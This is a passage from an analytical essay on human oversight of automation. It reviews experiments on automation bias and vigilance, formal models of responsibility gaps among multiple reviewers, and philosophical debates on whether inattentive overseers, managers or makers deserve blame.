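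The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the paired students' reluctance to report one, as happens with any rare signal, even without a robot partner. By the last quarter, they had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, whereas students working alone had been finding such defects throughout. Plain software labels might therefore have had the same effect as the robot. Cymek and colleagues did not include a group with such labels, and they recommend studying AI without a body next.

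The result also needs to be replicated with more people. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### The arithmetic of a double check

Engineers often estimate the value of a second check by multiplying miss rates. If the first inspector misses a share r of the defects, and the second misses a share h of those, the pair misses r × h of all defects.

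The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2 percent. Students working alone missed 15.4 percent of those same five, so if a person worked as well after the robot, the pair would miss 0.8 percent of all defects (0.052 × 0.154). But students paired with the robot missed 34 percent of the five, which raises the pair's miss rate to 1.8 percent (0.052 × 0.34).

| Who inspects | Share of defects missed |
|---|---|
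| A person alone | about 20% |
| The robot alone | 5.2% |
| Both, if the person works as well as when alone | 0.8% |
| Both, as observed | 1.8% |

The pair misses far fewer defects than the person alone and clearly fewer than the robot alone, so a manufacturer that cares only about missed defects has good reason to keep both. But relying on the 0.8 percent figure is dangerous. Suppose a customer will tolerate 1 percent of defects getting through. A manufacturer that assumes the person's misses are independent of the robot's would accept a robot that misses 6.5 percent (0.065 × 0.154 = 0.01). If the person behind it were as inattentive as the paired students were, 2.2 percent would get through, and the manufacturer would need a better robot.

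These figures come from five defects and one laboratory session, so they illustrate the method better than they predict any factory's results. Both groups judged the same five defects, so the gap between them comes from how people behaved. The figures probably leave out part of the problem, because in a real factory the robot may miss the faintest cracks, which are also the hardest for a person to see. The second inspector would then do worse on the defects the robot misses than on defects in general, even when fully alert.

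### When two people check

If people pay less attention when someone else is also inspecting, one remedy is to hide the first inspector's findings from the second. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared inspection with and without this blinding in separate experiments, each with about 60 people. In a task that imitated mammography, participants looked for the letter E in noisy images that also contained similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E.

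In the first experiment, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. People who believed they were half of a pair searched as much of each image, and for as long, as people working alone. A lone inspector found 40 percent of the targets. Two independent inspectors who each miss 60 percent would both miss 36 percent of the targets and together find 64 percent. The pairs found 71 percent, so knowing about a partner did not measurably reduce detection. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the session compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

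In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for three blocks and then stop, as though a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group. Going second therefore led people to spend less time searching than going first, but the experiment does not show that they spent less time than people working alone. In the last block, after the marks had stopped, pairs found 67 percent of the targets and people working alone found 36 percent.

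Seeing a partner's results does more harm when people are busy. Cymek describes two earlier experiments with Manzey in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Among second inspectors, only those who could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner cut their checking substantially. People also become complacent about automation when they have competing tasks, so the two problems may share a mechanism, even if only one involves a partner.

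An organisation could apply the blinded arrangement to a person and an AI by having both judge every case separately and flagging any case that either objects to. Unlike cognitive forcing, this gives the person no chance to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one, as many of the doctors judging heart sounds did. Pooling the answers would have kept the correct one, but it also keeps every false alarm, and someone has to deal with them all.

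Pairs do worse when both people watch the same automation at the same time. In experiments on a simulated chemical plant, each person in a pair cross-checked the automation less than a person working alone did. In one experiment, two people together checked no more than one person alone. Two aviation studies found that two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

Skitka found the same with 48 pairs and 48 individuals who flew the simulated flights with the faulty aid. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent, and having a second person made no significant difference. Two people who each miss 31 percent independently should both miss only about 10 percent. The comparison was a little unfair to the pairs, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and only the pilot could press the buttons, though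 real co-pilots have other duties too. In what seems to be the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found that crews and individuals were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong instructions.

It is not settled why a second inspector helps with images but not with a cockpit display. One likely reason is that inspectors have to go through every image before moving on, so each does at least some of the work. A person watching a display has nothing to complete, and neither partner can see that the other has stopped looking.

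Skitka's experiment also tested three ways of instructing participants. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Participants whose training explained the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training cannot prevent automation bias. This result is consistent with their conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training did reduce one kind of error. Training may work better on wrong instructions because people then have something specific to doubt, which they lack when the aid is silent.

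### One permitted action

In the cases so far, the overseer has been free to act but has relied on someone or something else. An organisation can also limit what the overseer can do, often for good safety reasons. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that software can then become a "moral buffer" that weakens users' sense of responsibility, especially if they see the computer as a legitimate authority. The paper is mainly about military systems and does not test its argument with an experiment.

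Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, supply some evidence. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, participants had up to seven seconds to respond from a set of six actions. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the available actions. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure.

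People with one permitted action decided faster than the other groups and more accurately, as one would expect when the only option left is the right one. After the crash, they agreed less that they had been responsible for it, and felt they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly among the groups with two, four and six options.

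The responsibility that participants stopped feeling did not shift to the developer, since those with one option held the developer no more responsible than the others did. Whether it shifted to the AI is less clear, because Faas and colleagues report no change in their abstract but a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups in their results.

Faas and colleagues read the results as a reason to leave overseers a meaningful choice, but the final flight makes that reading less certain. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet people with several useless options felt more responsible than people with one. Their sense of responsibility depended on having apparent alternatives and had little to do with any power to change the outcome. An organisation could exploit this by giving an overseer two buttons that make no difference, so that the overseer feels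 answerable for whatever happens. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. All participants also had the formal option of refusing every action, but they used it in under 2 percent of decisions, presumably because refusing did not help the drone.

The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. Their answers describe only how responsible they felt, and a person's sense of responsibility may not match the blame they deserve.

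### Making overseers answerable

Employers commonly respond to inattention by holding someone accountable for it. Research on social loafing gives some reason to expect this to work, since people make less effort when nobody can assess their contribution. In Cymek's second experiment, the first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks. They searched for longer than people working alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

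In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

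The evidence from working pilots is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed, and held some of them accountable for their performance. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. But when the researchers looked at the data afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they had been in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both students and commercial pilots, reports the same link between feeling accountable and checking, but it may include some of the same pilots, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

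This link may not be causal. Conscientious pilots probably both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case an employer could not get pilots to check by demanding that they feel accountable. Students and pilots may also differ because they start with different levels of accountability. A student in a laboratory ordinarily answers to nobody, so an experimenter can add a lot of accountability, whereas a pilot already answers to an airline and a regulator, so one more person asking for an explanation may add very little. Most professional overseers are more like the pilots. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, writes that there is surprisingly little research on the subject and that older findings may not apply to current systems.

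An overseer's incentive to check also depends on what she has to answer for. Suppose she approves 100 outputs a day without reading them, and the system gets one in a thousand wrong. The chance that a day's outputs are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. An employer who judges her by results would find nothing wrong on about nine days out of ten, and on the tenth would find a single error that a careful reviewer might also have missed. Accountability for outcomes therefore gives her little reason to check a reliable system.

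An employer could instead hold her accountable for the checking itself. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* offers some support for this, since the participants who did better felt accountable for how they used the automation. But the employer would need a way to measure checking, and the circuit-board experiment shows how hard that is to find. A log of mouse movements would have shown that the students with the robot covered almost the whole board and took as long as anyone else. The researchers could tell that these students were seeing less only from the five missed defects, which they could count because they already knew where the defects were.

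## When several people are responsible, or none is

A person may feel less responsible because others are present, even when she could have prevented the harm by herself. This feeling is separate from how many people could actually have prevented it. When several people oversee an AI system, that number can be all of them or none, depending on the rules they work under.

Political theorists discussed a version of this problem long before it arose with AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group, and Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the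 outcome, and did so willingly and knowingly. An official might answer that the decision would have gone through without her signature, or that nobody told her what she was signing.

Braham and van Hees (2009) replied in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that people are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. Whether anyone is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and logicians have since proposed exact definitions.

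### Gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what everyone before them did. If harm results, person i is responsible when this statement is true:

there is an action for person i such that, for every action of the people after i, no harm occurs

The statement takes earlier people's actions as given. There is diffusion of responsibility if two or more people meet the condition for the same harm, and a responsibility gap if nobody does. When people act simultaneously, the action has to guarantee safety whatever the others do.

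In one of their examples, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both dump their waste. Both do. Responsibility is diffused because either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. By contrast, their clemency example concerns the many US states where a death-row prisoner escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support clemency. If neither does, neither is responsible under this definition, because support from one of them would not have been enough.

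Many people will find the clemency result hard to accept, especially if the prisoner was innocent. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival idea, "seeing to it", under which a person is responsible for taking an action that made the harm certain. The board and the governor would then both be responsible. But the narrower definition is useful for finding out whether anyone acting alone had the power to prevent a harm.

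### Two reviewers

Suppose an AI system proposes to close a customer's account, which would be a harmful mistake, and two employees review the proposal. Under a veto rule, either employee can stop the closure. Under a joint-objection rule, the system goes ahead unless both object, so neither employee can stop it alone.

| What the reviewers do | Either can veto | Both must object |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Harm; both responsible (diffusion) | Harm; nobody responsible (gap) |
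| First objects, second approves | No harm | Harm; second reviewer responsible if she knew of the objection, otherwise nobody |
| First approves, second objects | No harm | Harm; nobody responsible (gap) |
| Both object | No harm | No harm |

The results reverse when the mistake is refusing something good. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with the launch procedure for US Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys at the same moment. If they launch the missiles, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and one officer fails to turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

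An organisation that gives each reviewer a veto has two responsible people for a wrongful approval, but none for a wrongful refusal when both reject the proposal. If it instead requires both reviewers to object before a proposal is refused, two people are responsible for a wrongful refusal and none for a wrongful approval when both approve. Switching between the two rules can't ensure that someone is responsible in both cases.

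The table counts only the reviewers. If the company that built the system could have guaranteed that the system would never make such a proposal, the company would be responsible under either rule, and the gap would disappear. Philosophers who debate responsibility gaps disagree about whether the maker of a system that learns has that much control. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

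### Making one person responsible

Organisations can shrink a responsibility gap by having people decide in turn. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. They choose their colours separately, turn up in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. Nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had chosen first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both would be responsible. If the men had chosen first, only Ann could have guaranteed a match, so she alone would be responsible for the failure.

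Taking turns does not always help. If two people could each prevent the harm when acting simultaneously, each still can when they act in turn, so responsibility remains diffused. Under the joint-objection rule, a gap also remains whenever the first reviewer approves, because the second can no longer prevent the harm.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for a gap like this one. Here it is the first reviewer, because if she had objected, the second reviewer could have stopped the proposal and would have been responsible for failing to. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, no one is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair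 fell ill and had no replacement, there is a gap at the second level too.

If the harm was avoidable, somebody is always responsible at some level, and when n people each act once, that level is at most n. According to Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a first-order gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and a second-order gap often arises because the leadership did not properly define the managers' roles. The alternative is to hold the two reviewers responsible as a group, since together they could have stopped the proposal. Jiang and Naumov object that this lets each member blame the other.

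Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, count responsibility for every outcome, good or bad. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, responsibility is diffused, because either could have made the bill law and so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao proved that when two people act in turn, the only way to avoid diffusion is to let one of them decide alone. With more people, it takes what they call an elected dictatorship, in which every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can choose any outcome. Their paper on responsibility gaps shows that avoiding gaps in yes-or-no decisions also requires an elected dictatorship, at least when everyone knows what has happened so far.

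An organisation has more freedom if it counts only harms, because it no longer needs a responsible person for every good outcome. But Jiang and Naumov's proof implies that a similar restriction applies to any procedure with exactly one responsible person for each harm. The first person who can guarantee safety must also determine whether the harm happens, because otherwise somebody later could become responsible as well.

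An organisation should hesitate before replacing the veto rule with a single decision-maker, because the customer would then have one chance of rescue instead of two. Jiang and Naumov argue that diffusion leads to buck-passing and the bystander effect, but their proofs don't test this psychological claim. In Cymek's experiment with blinded inspectors, people who believed they had a partner searched as thoroughly as people working alone. If reviewers work separately and cannot see each other's verdicts, formal diffusion may do little harm.

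### Checking a large procedure

With two reviewers, a four-row table is enough to find every gap. Each additional reviewer doubles the number of rows, so ten reviewers need 1,024 and thirty need more than a billion. Organisations write rules instead, such as "any two of these five managers may approve, unless the legal department objects". Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps or diffusion when it is described by a compact rule like this.

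No known method can efficiently check every procedure for diffusion or for gaps, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking that a procedure has no diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it has no gap is Π₃-complete. The subscript counts the alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" in the question. Ruling out a gap means showing that for every combination of choices that ends in harm, there is a person with an action that avoids the harm for every response by later people. That makes three layers, one more than for diffusion, so gaps are probably harder to rule out. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither problem is only Π₂-complete, which makes it no harder in this sense than checking for diffusion alone.

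These results concern the worst case. If someone lists every possible sequence of decisions, the time a computer needs to check for gaps grows only moderately with the length of the list, though the list may be enormous. Many real procedures are also small or simple. But a company with dozens of sign-offs, exceptions and escalation rules can't assume that software will find every gap in them.

### Degrees of responsibility

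So far, a person has been either responsible or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a scale instead. If a person's action helped cause an outcome, their degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would have made the difference. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have had to switch before one more vote mattered, so k = 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

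When both reviewers approve the harmful proposal under the veto rule, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because either could have stopped it alone. Under the joint-objection rule, each has a degree of 1/2, because an objection from one would have mattered only if the other had objected too. Jiang and Naumov find a responsibility gap in this second case, but Chockler and Halpern's definition makes both reviewers partly responsible.

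The degrees add up to 2 under the veto rule and 1 under joint objection, so they are not shares of a fixed total. If ten reviewers all approve, each has a degree of 1 under the veto rule and 1/10 under joint objection. The students who heard the seizure over the intercom were in a position like that of reviewers with a veto, since any one of them could have fetched help. By this measure, a student who did nothing was just as responsible with four other listeners as with none, although students in the larger group were much less likely to act.

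The two approaches also disagree when one reviewer objects and the other approves, neither knowing what the other is doing. Under joint objection, the proposal goes ahead. Jiang and Naumov's condition makes nobody responsible, because the reviewer who approved could not have been sure that her objection would be enough. Chockler and Halpern take her colleague's actual objection as given, so she has a degree of 1 and the colleague has 0. Their answer seems closer to what most people would say once they knew the facts, while Jiang and Naumov's is closer to what she could have controlled at the time.

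Degrees also depend on how much detail the model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Similarly, if an AI system acts as soon as it receives one approval, a second reviewer who approves a minute later may have a degree of 0 rather than 1/2.

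### The reviewer who was not looking

Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, a reviewer with a veto is responsible for every harmful proposal she approves, whether she studied it and misjudged it or clicked without reading. She is responsible even if she couldn't have told a good proposal from a bad one, because rejecting everything would have prevented the harm.

The definition is this broad because it treats a minimum requirement for responsibility as sufficient. The requirement comes from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969, in a paper that argued against it. Under this principle, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov count everyone who could have guaranteed safety as responsible. One of their own examples shows that this is very different from blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light,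 and a lorry crashed into the back of his car. The lorry driver could not have avoided the collision at that point, but the uncle could have by driving on, so the definition makes only the uncle responsible. If the model began earlier, when the lorry driver could have kept a safe distance, he would be responsible too.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) narrows the definition by requiring that a person not only had a way to prevent the outcome but also knew what that way was. This means the same action must work in every situation the person cannot tell apart from the real one. In one example, a driver sees a truck with failed brakes approaching an intersection. She can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, but she can't tell which will work because she doesn't know the truck's speed. If she chooses wrongly, she is not to blame under this definition.

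Even if the reviewer can't tell harmful proposals from harmless ones, she remains responsible for the harm, because she knows that rejecting everything would prevent it. She is not responsible if the outcome in question is a wrong decision, which includes rejecting a good proposal. Approving is then wrong if the proposal is harmful and rejecting is wrong if it is harmless, so she knows no safe strategy. This is the fairer description for someone whose job is to let good proposals through, but the logic does not determine which outcome to choose.

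A knowledge condition can only remove people from the list of those responsible, so it reduces diffusion but creates more gaps. If two reviewers can each veto a proposal but neither has the information to judge it, then under this condition nobody is responsible for a wrong decision.

In Naumov and Tao's paper on responsibility gaps, a person is responsible if, at any earlier point in the process, they knew how to prevent the outcome. This condition separates a reviewer who could not have known about a mistake from one who did not look. If a reviewer could have found the mistake by reading the file, then before deciding she knew a strategy that would work whether the proposal was good or bad, which was to read the file and then choose. She is therefore responsible for the wrong decision if she skipped the file. She would not be responsible if the file lacked the relevant facts.

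Chockler and Halpern draw a similar distinction with numbers. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should expect to have, given what they know before acting. Suppose a reviewer with a veto believes that one proposal in a thousand is harmful, and approves one unread. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the proposal is harmful, so her degree of blame is 0.001. It could be close to 1 if measured by what she would have known after reading the proposal. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over which state of knowledge matters. They also say that their definitions do not settle moral responsibility, because they leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken.

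The choice of outcome matters even more when the workload is too large. Suppose the reviewer receives 400 files a day and has time to read 100. She could have read any particular file, so under the knowledge condition she is responsible for each wrong decision she makes on an unread one. But she has no strategy that guarantees a day without wrong decisions, so she is not responsible for the fact that some occur. Her employer, who sets the number of files, may have such a strategy.

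All these definitions start from a list of the actions each person can take, and someone has to decide what to include. Reading a file clearly belongs on the list, but paying close attention for eight hours while almost nothing goes wrong is a more doubtful entry, given how quickly Mackworth's watchers began to miss signals.

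## Does an inattentive overseer deserve blame?

If nobody can pay close attention through eight uneventful hours, blaming an overseer for failing to do so seems unfair. Blaming anyone else may seem unfair too. The argument that nobody deserves blame goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control and knew what she was doing, either at the time or through an earlier choice for which she deserves blame.
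2. An overseer whose attention has lapsed involuntarily has neither control nor knowledge at the time.
3. Accepting a badly designed job is not a choice for which she deserves blame.
4. The people who built and deployed the system could not foresee the particular error.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Philosophers usually treat control and awareness as each necessary for moral responsibility, and as sufficient together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns soldiers working with AI, similarly holds that a person is blameworthy only if they know the situation, can intervene, and have autonomy over the decision. An overseer who has stopped paying attention fails to meet at least the knowledge requirement.

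But accepting the job is rarely the only choice an overseer makes before the harm. She may open a video, keep quiet about being tired, or sign files she hasn't read. Some philosophers also deny that a person must notice something to deserve blame for it.

### Blame for what one did not notice

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman accept that blame requires awareness. They conclude that people deserve blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance traces back to an act they performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, they should not. Suppose an operator's mind wanders and she misses a pedestrian. Since she was unaware of the pedestrian, she deserves blame only if she deserves blame for being unaware. People can't decide at will what to believe, so that blame must come from something she did earlier, such as staying up all night. The philosopher Holly Smith calls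 this a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. But the operator deserves blame for staying up only if she knew at the time that it was wrong. If she didn't know, she deserves blame only if she deserves blame for that ignorance, which must be traced back in the same way.

Few people who cause harm unwittingly have such a moment in their past, and Rosen thinks it may be impossible to find out who does. Most ordinary blame for unwitting harm would then be unjustified. This would excuse not only overseers but also managers who sincerely believed that one operator per car was enough.

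The most modest reply is to require less awareness for blame. A driver can know that her employer bans phones without thinking about the ban as she picks hers up. Zimmerman objects that a belief plays no part in a person's reasons unless she has it consciously in mind. But people act on background beliefs all the time, and if only conscious beliefs counted, anyone could avoid blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can deserve blame if she merely suspects that what she is doing is wrong. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that it can be enough for her to know she risks forgetting something important.

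George Sher argues that blame does not require awareness. In his best-known example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which has never taken long. A dispute at the school keeps her for several hours, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was not wrong. Sher thinks she deserves blame anyway, because she could and should have remembered, and because her forgetting came from traits that make her who she is, such as her anxiety about conflict.

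Angela Smith also allows blame without awareness, but for a different reason. Forgetting a friend's birthday can show that one doesn't care enough about the friend. She argues against Sher that a blameworthy lapse must reflect what the person judges to be important, not just result from their psychology.

These accounts disagree about a lapse that almost anyone would have had. Sher counts even the neurophysiological mechanisms behind a person's thoughts among the traits that make her who she is, so he could attribute a lapse at the end of a dull shift to the operator. Smith would attribute it to her only if it showed that she cared too little about pedestrians. Drifting off doesn't show that, since well-motivated radar observers did it too. Smith's account seems fairer here, but it is hard to apply from outside, because an operator who looks away after 73 uneventful trips may be indifferent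 to pedestrians or just too confident in the car.

When Sher claims that the person could have noticed, he means that she would have noticed in an appropriate range of similar situations. Suppose that operators in their third hour notice a certain hazard three times out of four. Each of them is capable of noticing it, yet out of 100 equally conscientious operators, about 25 will miss it, and they may have done nothing differently from the other 75. Neil Levy makes the related objection that we can't reasonably demand that a capacity work on a given occasion if whether it does is partly a matter of chance. An employer can more reasonably expect a low miss rate over many shifts, but that rate depends heavily on shift length and breaks, which the employer controls.

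Samuel Murray replies to worries like this by arguing that people have a capacity for vigilance that gives them direct control over how aware they are. That is plausible for a few minutes of driving but much less so for a long watch, because urging Mackworth's watchers to be attentive had no effect.

### Three overseers

Even if a person deserves no blame for the lapse itself, she may deserve blame for an earlier choice that led to it. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we can trace his inability to his decision to drink before driving. How well tracing works for an overseer depends on why she wasn't paying attention.

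| Overseer | Why she misses the error | Earlier choice that might deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| The video watcher | She is watching a programme on her phone in a test car | Starting the programme |
| The drowsy operator | She has been monitoring an uneventful road for hours | Continuing after she notices that she is tired |
| The overloaded reviewer | She receives 400 files a day and has time to read 100 | Approving unread files without telling anyone |

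We hardly need to trace the video watcher's blame back to an earlier choice, because she can look up at any moment. Her lapse is voluntary, so the argument that nobody is to blame doesn't cover her. She doesn't know about this particular pedestrian, but she knows that somebody might step into the road, which is why her employer put a person in the seat. Philosophers disagree about whether she must foresee the exact kind of harm that occurs or only that someone might be hurt. If the general belief is enough, she deserves blame. Rosen could still excuse her if months of smooth trips had convinced her that watching the video was harmless, but most people will see that as a reason to doubt his theory. An employer that removes her colleague and never checks the cabin footage makes the video more tempting, but she still chooses to watch it.

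Suppose an operator becomes drowsy even though she slept well, put her phone away and followed the rota. If she felt her eyes closing and could have pulled over without penalty, we can trace the lapse to her decision to drive on. But someone who is losing alertness may not realise it. If she noticed nothing, the only choice left to blame her for is taking the job, and she probably doesn't deserve blame for that. An employer who advertises a safety role implies that a person can perform it. Even an applicant who had read Bainbridge on how hard it is to monitor automation for long might reasonably think that a poor overseer was better than none.

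After three months on the job, an overseer may know that her attention drifts in the third hour of a shift. If she starts another shift without mentioning it, she is knowingly risking other people's lives. How much blame she deserves then depends on whether she had someone to tell and what she stood to lose by telling them. An employer who reads such reports from many operators has better evidence of the problem than she does, and fewer excuses for ignoring it.

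The overloaded reviewer knows she is approving files she hasn't read, and her excuse is that she can't read them all. This only partly excuses her, because she could leave the 300 unread files undecided, mark them as unread, or tell her manager. If she records them as reviewed, she deserves blame for a false record that other people will rely on, even if every file turns out to be correct. She may also deserve blame for how she chooses the 100 she does read, for example if she picks the short ones rather than those where a mistake would do most harm. But if she reports the backlog and her manager tells her to keep approving, she deserves little blame for the errors she misses, and the manager deserves a lot.

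The claim that accepting a bad job isn't blameworthy therefore holds up fairly well, but it excuses only a narrow group of overseers, those who had no better option during the job or couldn't have known they needed one.

### What makers and managers could foresee

If the overseer has a good excuse, nobody is to blame only if the makers and managers have one too. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines they do. Normally the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. If it doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

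A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither half of the rule. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system in an office tower adjusts itself to the traffic in the building, and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour while he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters. It learns by trial and error, so its makers can't remove all its errors without stopping it from learning. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. (Jiang and Naumov's formal gap is narrower, since it concerns only who could have guaranteed that no harm occurred.)

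Matthias thought human supervision would often be impossible because the machine may have better information than the supervisor or act too fast. He added that if an expert could check every result, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Organisations have since compromised by employing people who check much less than an expert would. An inattentive overseer could have caught the error at least some of the time, so this case differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises because supervision is impossible.

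Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon kills the wrong people. Its programmers may have warned that this could happen, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using these weapons is wrong.

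Both arguments depend on the claim that nobody could foresee the particular error. But Matthias admits in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. If so, a manufacturer can deserve blame for creating a risk even if it couldn't foresee exactly how the harm would happen. We already blame someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, even though they can't predict which child will pick it up.

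Uber's managers knew that the software made mistakes and that some operators broke the phone ban. They could easily have foreseen the combination of imperfect software and an inattentive operator, and that combination is what mattered for blame, even though nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would misclassify Elaine Herzberg in Tempe that night. The braking delay was also someone's decision rather than something the car had learned on the road.

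Rosen would still excuse a manager who never realised he was doing wrong. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that ignorance can deserve blame without any earlier conscious wrongdoing. He thinks people are to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to find out but failed to because of vices such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. A supervisor who has cabin footage and doesn't look at it is a fair example. Levy objects that we can't expect people to investigate if their own beliefs give them no reason to. Uber's supervisors had a reason, because they had already dismissed operators for using phones.

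### Denials of the gap

Some philosophers argue that there is no responsibility gap even when a machine is unpredictable. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander is blameworthy because the harm depended on a human decision to start the machine. But many decisions are necessary for a harm, including the decision to build the machine, and most of them deserve no blame. If starting the machine were enough, an operator who started a car and watched the road perfectly would deserve blame for a fault she had no time to correct.

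Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can reply that deciding whether to send a weapon is a much cruder form of control than choosing whom it kills. Himmelreich's view seems more convincing for managers of overseers, who decide how many people watch, for how long and with what warnings. These decisions affect how often harm occurs, even though they don't determine any single accident.

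*Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (Köhler, Roughley and Sauer 2017) argues that our everyday ways of assigning responsibility can handle new technology. If someone took an unreasonable risk, we can blame that person. If everyone took reasonable care, the harm is an accident and there is no blame to assign. This works well when we know what reasonable care is. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold a similar view, and compare AI failures to the collapse of a carefully built bridge. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) replies that engineers have settled standards for bridges, but people disagree about what counts as due care with AI. Letting engineers set that standard would also let them decide when to excuse themselves.

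Researchers have known since the 1940s about the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect signals during prolonged monitoring. Nobody knows the ideal length of a monitoring shift for every system, but an employer who plans for hours of unbroken attention can't claim that the standards are new.

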